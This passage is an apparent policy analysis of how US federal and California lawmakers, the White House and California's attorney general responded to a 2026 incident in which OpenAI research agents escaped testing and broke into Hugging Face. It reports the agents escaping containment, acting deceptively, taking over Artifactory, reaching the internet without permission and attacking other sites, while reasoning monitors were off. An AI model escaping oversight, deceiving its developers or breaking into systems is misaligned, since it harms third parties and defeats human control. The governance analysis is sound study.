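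Still, the dates make the accord more useful because they allow a simple test of compliance, and the 2023 pledges offered few of those. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any company that can't will have missed a deadline that the White House announced on its behalf.

### The case for self-regulation

Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

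Trump's main argument was that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. He told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The argument has some merit, since the companies employ many of the people who understand the systems best. But the Hugging Face investigation is evidence against it, because outsiders corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. Working at OpenAI mattered less for this than having access, which a law can compel.

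Speed is a better argument for the accord, because Congress was at an impasse over its own bills. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the technology had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier legislative proposals. A statute would also have needed time to take effect, as New York's did. If the six companies meet their deadlines, they will have auditors about three months after signing.

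The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the pact on similar grounds. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Some obvious ones are who may dismiss an auditor, whether the public will see any of the findings, and what happens if a company's board does not act on a bad report.

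The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and said of models that are not used for good, "we are going to nab them", naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. His answer covers misuse, but no human had directed the agents in July, and the FBI can't do much about a developer that runs a dangerous test carelessly but lawfully.

### The case for liability and law

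Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, according to Duball. Pascal believes the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions that harm the American people. Self-policing is weak against that pressure. A developer that keeps its promise and delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were spared an accident. Liability makes the developer pay for some of the damage when accidents happen.

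The companies do take lawsuits seriously. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI already faced a class action under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs also dispute that OpenAI can escape responsibility by arguing that its agents acted on their own.

But liability would have been a weak deterrent in July. The known damage was small, so even a complete victory for the victims might have cost OpenAI little compared with what it spends on computing. A catastrophe, on the other hand, could cost more than any developer could pay. Courts also act only after the harm, whereas in July somebody needed to stop a test. Pascal therefore asks for both regulation and liability, since neither can substitute for the other.

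Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the accord "a start". Its text includes a line about possibly turning the measures into laws or regulations eventually. By Basu's account, however, Sacks treated the work as finished. The Biden administration had also presented its 2023 pledges as a first step, but Congress never followed them with legislation.

### How a broken promise could reach a court

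The "morally binding" accord does not by itself impose legal consequences on a company that ignores it, but a voluntary promise can acquire legal force in several ways.

The best-established way to enforce a voluntary commitment is the law on deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company can violate it by saying something about its conduct that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them, even if no law requires the conduct itself. For example, Facebook told users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged it with deception in 2011, and the settlement put Facebook under a formal order but carried no fine. The company paid $5 billion eight years later, after the FTC concluded that it had broken the order.

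The accord is a poor basis for such a case because it describes what companies "should" establish, and a company that has not yet done so has hardly lied. A later statement that the controls are in place would be much easier to test. If a developer announces in January that an independent auditor found its monitoring effective, and the auditor did not, the developer has made a false factual claim. The December deadlines could therefore give the accord some legal weight by prompting companies to make specific public statements. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles by early December, after a meeting with King Charles III. The principles commit them to "a human-centred approach", and it would be hard to prove in court that anyone had broken that commitment.

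Somebody also has to bring the case. Duball noted that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with problems, and an administration that favours self-policing may not be eager to sue companies for doing it badly. State attorneys general do not need its permission to sue, and most states have their own laws against deceptive business practices, so a company could be sued in California over a promise it made at the White House. Investors could sue too. A company that sells shares to the public can owe investors damages for a material falsehood in its registration documents, even if it did not intend to deceive them, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that autumn.

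Contracts offer another way to enforce such commitments, but the accord itself may not be one. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and it is hard to see what the companies received for signing, apart from the president's goodwill. Trump's phrase would also help a company argue that nobody had meant to create a legal duty. However, a bank buying access to a model could insist on a contract that requires the developer to keep an independent auditor and report serious failures. If the developer did not comply, the bank could claim damages or leave. The federal government could do the same as a customer, and a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment risks triple damages under the False Claims Act.

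Contracts mostly protect the people who sign them. A stranger whose servers a model breaks into usually can't sue under an agreement between the developer and a bank. The stranger would have to argue negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The minimum standards due in January could help with that argument, because courts often look at an industry's own standards when deciding what reasonable care required. But they aren't bound by those standards. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though few others in the trade supplied them. A developer that met the standards would also cite them in its defence, so a low minimum might protect companies more than victims.

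### What kind of control the accord adds

The accord is a public commitment. Its third layer looks like the compulsory audit at the fourth level of the scale, but no law requires a company to let the auditor in, keep the auditor on or publish the result. The developer can end the audit, which makes it closer to advice. The routes through the courts do not change this, because the company still decides whether a model is safe enough to train or release.

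Self-governance therefore survived, but its form changed. Before September, each developer wrote its own framework and decided how much outsiders could examine it. The six signatories have now accepted a common structure, with an auditor and independent directors who should learn of problems even when executives would rather they didn't. They have also agreed to work towards common standards. Nuclear operators did something somewhat similar through an industry body after Three Mile Island, but they already had a federal regulator that could shut them down.

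The White House also has some informal power over the companies. It buys their products, shapes the export rules that Nvidia depends on and can publicly embarrass a chief executive. A president who cared about the January standards could probably secure them without a statute. But this power depends on the president's continuing interest, and nothing obliges a president to use it on a favoured company, or on any company when other news takes priority. It also doesn't require any official to read an auditor's report, however alarming, and the board that receives the report can decide to continue.

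## Bills in Congress for audits, shutdown powers and bans

The September White House accord was not binding, and only Congress could impose rules that bind developers nationwide. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, but members had introduced bills ranging from a voluntary register of AI flaws to a ban on superintelligence. The most detailed was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July.

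### A draft from before the accident

The bill's main ideas predate the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared. Obernolte and Trahan had published a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, at the start of June, five weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents, frontier AI frameworks and independent verification organisations among the draft's defined terms, and these are still the core of the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill's text is dated 22 July, so the accident can have influenced only the last day or so of drafting.

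An earlier event, Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April, may have done more to get the bill started. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to that announcement, which described the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and Bullock saw the change most clearly in what Trump's officials said and did. Anthropic had concluded in February that evidence of dangerous capabilities was not moving governments, but its own evidence apparently did so two months later.

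The accident gave sponsors of the FRONTIER Act a new argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill mentions neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, responded to the accident in August by asking for new language on containing models, and that he also asked for a September committee vote.

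### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below. Revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
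| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register; report every three months on the risks of models used in-house |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough |

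A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and receive the incident reports, and could demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after an accident. Developers would lose some real freedom, because an outsider would write part of their rules. But the bill creates no standalone regulator. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would work inside the existing department, so an administration that disliked regulation could choose someone who shared its view.

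The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If training becomes much cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model without reaching any of the tiers, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI could afford that for quite a while. The US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, could also seek a court order to comply, which the company would find harder to ignore.

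### Licences for auditors, registration for developers

The bill would license auditors but not developers. A large developer would have to register before building or running a frontier model, but registering would mean paying a fee and filing a statement of its addresses, owners and contacts. The Under Secretary could not reject the statement on the grounds that a model looked dangerous.

An independent verification organisation would have to meet much stricter requirements. It would have to submit a plan describing its testing methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. It would lose the licence if it stopped being independent, departed seriously from its plan or let its methods become obsolete.

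An auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives auditors a good reason to put their criticisms in writing. Other parts of the bill would make it easier for them to be lenient. Developers would choose their own auditors, and auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so a careless auditor might lose its licence but would not owe them damages.

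Auditors would apply a loose standard. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. For example, a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would have an expected loss of $1 billion. It would pass easily if its developer expected $50 billion in benefits, even if a cheap safeguard could have halved the risk. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of such damage.

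Still, this part of the bill addresses the probable failure in July, a weak framework that a compliance audit could have missed. A verification organisation would have had to assess whether the framework was adequate, including for models the company used only internally.

But the auditor would have to report only every six months, unless new information overturned its earlier findings. The developer would then have two weeks to explain what it planned to do. If the plan was poor, the auditor would say so in an opinion sent to the Under Secretary, who would ordinarily have no power to impose a fix. The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an auditor after the first suitable one got its licence. If the bill had become law in December 2026, developers might not have had to hire an auditor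 until the middle of 2028 or later.

### The emergency power to halt a model

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days, and courts normally could not block it during that time. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order would risk a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

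This is the fifth of the six levels of outside control. It would end self-governance in an emergency, but the developer would still decide at other times. The danger must be present or impending, and as large as the one in Anthropic's draft bill, which left the order to a judge.

An order would not require the harm to have happened already, so one in July is at least imaginable. On 12 July the agents held keys to Hugging Face's production databases and cloud accounts, and many companies download models from the platform. An official could have argued that damage above the $1 billion threshold was a real possibility. That argument would have been much harder to make before the break-in. Afterwards, OpenAI did not know where its agents were, so it could not have told the Secretary.

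The government's best source of early warning might be a developer's own employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the bill wouldn't protect employees from being fired for making such a report, and the channel wouldn't cover a developer that was breaking the rules but hadn't yet had an incident.

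The bill would also limit the government by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might welcome this protection from improvised orders. But a president who faced an unforeseen danger would have to fit it into the bill's definitions.

### What would happen to state laws

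The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this provision is aimed at. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

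The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, states could not strengthen them on those subjects until Congress changed the law.

On a plain reading, the bill could also let SB 53's requirements lapse months before federal ones replaced them. It sets no delay for preemption, which would presumably begin as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports.

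Opinions of the bill differ mostly over this trade. Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its preemption made it worse than no law. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the July bill, as Trahan's office reported in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Its analyst Nicholas Garcia wrote that the frontier "needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails".

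Bullock's objection is weaker against the July version, which leaves more to the states. It is also weaker if the alternative is a state law that requires only disclosure, because the federal bill adds compulsory audits and a power to halt a model. But the bill would stop states from strengthening their own laws in any of the three areas after the next accident.

### Trahan's revisions of 19 November

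On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her news release carried by Targeted News Service. The update would create an Office of AI Security, let officials order developers to correct faults, require reports of near misses and preserve stronger state laws.

The correction orders close the largest gap in the July version, which would have let a developer continue without acting on its auditor's criticism. If officials can issue these orders without first finding an imminent catastrophe, the bill would give them the fifth level of control in everyday cases too. For instance, after the Artifactory takeover in early July, an official could have ordered OpenAI to turn on its monitors before it resumed testing.

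The events of the summer also support the case for near-miss reporting. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of close calls, because the same faults tend to show up in harmless incidents before they cause a crash. In May, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, and nobody outside the company heard about it. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a federal database of AI flaws, but it would depend on voluntary reports, and developers would have the least reason to report their most embarrassing flaws.

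Preserving stronger state laws would answer Bullock's main objection. It would also take away much of what the industry hoped to gain from the bill, since developers would again have to follow different rules in different states. The revision therefore improves the bill as a safety law but probably makes it harder to pass while Republicans control Congress.

### Shutdown powers, federal testing and a ban

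News of a House "kill switch" bill broke on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This bill had the most direct connection with the accident, and it aimed at the fifth level of control. Officials with a shutdown power would still need to know when to use it. In July they would have needed reports from inside OpenAI, which the FRONTIER Act's less dramatic provisions would supply.

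In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework in 2023 that called for an independent body to license developers of advanced AI. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, was more cautious. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, ban them from releasing a model if they did not take part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

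A developer would have to take the Energy Department's test but would not have to pass it, so the bill amounts to a compulsory government audit, but the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The bill predates the accident by ten months but suits it quite well. Government testers, unlike private auditors, do not depend on the developer for their next contract.

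The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the only one of these bills that would clearly create a standalone regulator. It also goes beyond licensing, the top of the scale, because it would ban some systems outright. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would make today's AI a crime. The bill's effect depends heavily on its list of traits, since a broad list would block ordinary products and a narrow one would let developers train systems to avoid the listed traits.

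| Bill | Highest level of outside control | Link to the accident | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Order to halt, in emergencies only | Not in the text, but a sponsor cited it | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, November update | Orders to correct faults | Revised after it | Office of AI Security |
| House "kill switch" bill | Order to halt or restrict | Unveiled two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Federal government |
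| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing, possibly licensing later | None; it dates from 2025 | Energy Department |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban | Introduced two months after it | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

### The Senate inquiry and public opinion

Hawley also opened an investigation into the break-in in September. A Senate inquiry can put executives under oath, and a committee can subpoena documents, though an inquiry can't fine a developer or stop a training run. Testimony and documents might help settle how far OpenAI was to blame, since METR and Redwood Research did not examine its safeguards. Hawley already had a bill and needed an argument for it, so he is a good example of what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur.

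Most of the public supported the reformers, but had done so since well before the accident. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. Because support was already that high a year before the accident, a large majority afterwards would not show that the accident had changed anyone's mind.

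In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most adults think AI is developing too fast. People who hold this view might want anything from a warning label to a ban, and the issue may not decide their vote. Politicians can safely ignore even an opinion held by 80 per cent of the public if few people would change their vote over it, whereas the industry cares about the details of these bills every day.

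### Why Congress had passed nothing by December

Some members of both parties tried to use the accident to press for action. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office, includes their letter and links it to the Hugging Face attack. Twenty-six members launched an AI safety caucus on 19 November and also cited the break-in, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

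President Trump's opposition was probably the largest obstacle. Smalley found it notable that seven of the caucus's 26 founders were Republicans, given the White House's "steadfast opposition to regulating AI". Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and no AI safety bill had close to that much support. Trump did not need to use his veto, however, because Republican leaders decided which bills came to a vote and had little reason to send him one he did not want. The September accord also gave hesitant members an excuse to wait, since the companies had just promised to do some of what the bills would require.

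People who wanted a federal law disagreed over whether it should preempt state rules. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Many companies wanted a single national standard, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promoted one as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. But the Washington Examiner reported that some activists on both left and right wanted far-reaching state rules, and that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The preemption clause therefore made the bill attractive to industry but lost it votes in both parties.

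The U.S. House of Representatives sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which added to the difficulty because each has a claim to the subject and little reason to give it up. The bill had gone no further by early September. In June the Science Committee had advanced a separate bill by Obernolte to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing office, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The June draft would have raised that office's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), but the FRONTIER Act gave the main role to the new Under Secretary.

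One lawmaker tried to avoid these disputes with a bill that covered only incident reporting, hoping a smaller measure would attract both parties, PYMNTS reported. That bill did not become law either. Committee rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the September letter mentioned dozens of bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved and that were waiting for the leaders to schedule a vote.

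The election left little time to change the leaders' minds. The letter came only seven weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, and members spent much of that time campaigning. Congress has a few weeks after an election to finish its business, and it usually gives priority to spending and defence. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

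This pattern fits the two-window version of Kingdon's theory. The accident was linked to a proposal almost at once, because the FRONTIER Act was nearly finished when OpenAI made its disclosure, but the proposal then stalled before adoption. Four and a half months is also a short time. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and the president signed Congress's oil-spill law nearly 17 months later, in August 1990. Birkland's two-year test period would run until the summer of 2028.

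### What the next Congress could change

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and will chair its committees. They could hold votes on bills that Republican leaders would have left waiting, and they are more likely to choose Trahan's November version, which preserves stronger state laws, than the July one. House committees could also subpoena OpenAI's records without Republican agreement. Casar said in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was a priority for the new Congress. That ban would be narrower than the ban on superintelligence and might attract more support.

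The new majority can't make law by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so supporters will need Republican votes, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A stand-alone licensing law therefore looks very unlikely. Incident reporting or compulsory audits have a better chance, particularly if supporters can attach them to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

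## California: auditing laws, an executive order and a lawsuit

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California was the only American state with a frontier AI law in force. Its legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing and issued an executive order on AI safety, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The accident influenced the lawsuit most and the auditing laws least.

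### The vetoed bill and the law in force

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against intruders and a way to shut the model down completely. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Technology companies campaigned against the bill. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill.

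Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned", according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. He objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether anybody was using them for something risky. The accident weakens that argument because OpenAI's research model had no customers and no use outside training and testing, so a law based only on how companies use their models would not have covered it.

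SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in either. Its ban on unreasonably risky models had an exception for training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI would say it was doing roughly that. A yearly audit would probably have been too slow to matter. The 72-hour reporting rule looks more useful, because it covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, provided this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, but the agents' takeover of Artifactory in early July was at least a plausible case for a report.

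Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 after legislators weakened it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of models used in-house confidential. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they result in harm, which is presumably why a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt. Without that last change, OpenAI might well have had to report the July break-in.

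SB 53 applied to OpenAI in July, and probably to the research model too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes reinforcement learning. Besides publishing and following a framework, OpenAI had to send quarterly risk summaries and any incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

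Pho reports that the state concluded the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which would mean OpenAI had no duty to report it. Evidence of deception that emerged in August weakens that conclusion. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI sent a report anyway, because the law keeps these reports confidential and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

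Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is a fair description, but until someone updates the law, its main source of information about accidents is what developers choose to publish.

### The auditing laws of 9 September

Another weakness of SB 53 is that it requires no outside check on whether a developer follows its framework. California's new auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, address this. SB 813 creates a system of independent verification organisations that can assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

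AB 1405 regulates "covered audits", which are broadly assessments of an AI system by someone outside the company responsible for it. The auditor has to enrol with the state and meet the standards. This should make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly consultant and call the result an independent audit. But the registry isn't due until 2029. The six companies in the White House accord are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, so their first audits will probably come before California has a list of qualified auditors.

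The two laws also do more to create auditors than to make developers use them. As Fox-Sowell describes them, a frontier developer can still decline an audit. Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This is compulsory audit, the fourth of the six levels of outside control. California has built much of what such a requirement would need, including a way to tell real auditors from nominal ones, so if a later legislature adds the requirement, it could take effect much faster.

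The accident had little to do with the origin of either law. Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, 17 months before the break-in, and had to finish with them by the end of the session in August 2026 regardless of the accident. The accident may have won some votes, and it gave Newsom a reason to sign. He said that "recent incidents" reinforced what California had long recognised about the need for safeguards, and "reinforced" seems accurate. In Kingdon's terms, the accident opened a window for whichever proposal was ready. California therefore got a law about auditors, although a registry would not have helped during the July break-in.

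### The executive order of 18 September

Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order revives an idea from SB 1047, that the state should help decide what counts as safe. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, with members from inside and outside government, to oversee regulations on matters such as auditing. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks.

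An executive order cannot revive the rest of SB 1047 by itself. A governor can tell agencies what to work on, but the agencies need authority from the legislature before they can fine a private company, require it to install a shutdown mechanism or forbid it from releasing a model. The agencies could write rules for companies that sell AI to the state, because the state can set conditions on what it buys. They could also draft standards for the legislature to adopt. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the next governor can withdraw the order or let the work lapse.

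The accident probably had more influence on the order than on the auditing laws. No bill had been waiting for a signature, and Newsom had rejected stricter rules two years earlier, when the danger was still mostly hypothetical. The jump in models' capabilities during 2026 might have changed his mind even without the accident. Still, the order is the clearest case in California of an official moving towards rules he had once rejected.

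### The attorney general's complaint

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena came a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued first, filing a case against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

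California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as pollution of a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

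The central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws in computer networks and often behaved deceptively, but tested them without the protections it puts on public models. According to the complaint, OpenAI then "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report, including the message board that staff found in May and the alert on 27 June. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable, because its agents had already escaped. It has a better argument about scale, because several hundred agents joining an attack on another company was much worse than anything its staff had seen before.

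OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and Bonta also uses those warnings in the complaint as proof that the company knew the risk. This inference is reasonable, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who wants developers to speak openly about danger, because a company that had never studied the problem could more easily plead ignorance.

The complaint alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or entered databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

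Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed 27. That gap is the most damaging part of the case, although the total would not distinguish an attack on a hospital from an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have. SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few of the incidents, if any, so withholding them might have been lawful in itself. The legal problem is OpenAI's public statements at the time. If it said that its tests were under control, the more than 50 undisclosed failures make that statement look misleading.

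OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", according to Smalley. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misalignment. It also complained that Bonta was singling it out. Most of this response concerns what OpenAI did after the break-in, but the suit is mainly about its earlier conduct. The independent report does not help much in judging that conduct, because it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

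Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If every misleading message to a customer counts, the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million in an earlier Unfair Competition Law case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge in that case had counted individual brochures and other communications as violations.

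### How a safety promise becomes evidence

OpenAI wrote its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, voluntarily, years before SB 53 required one. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI then failed to set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for. According to the complaint, OpenAI also assured the public that its experimental tests ran "under strict control and with constant oversight". The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the July tests.

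As under federal deception law, Bonta needs a statement specific enough to mislead people, and a claim of constant oversight should qualify. Under the Unfair Competition Law, an attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a customer read the statement and lost money because of it. Bonta's case is stronger on the assurances about monitoring than on the framework as a whole, which is harder to judge because OpenAI may have fully complied with a weak rule.

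Bonta could also have sued under SB 53, which forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The maximum fine per violation is 400 times higher than under the older laws. But SB 53's good-faith exemption applies here too, and its remedy is a fine. Bonta probably preferred the older laws because a judge can use them to order changes in how OpenAI runs its tests.

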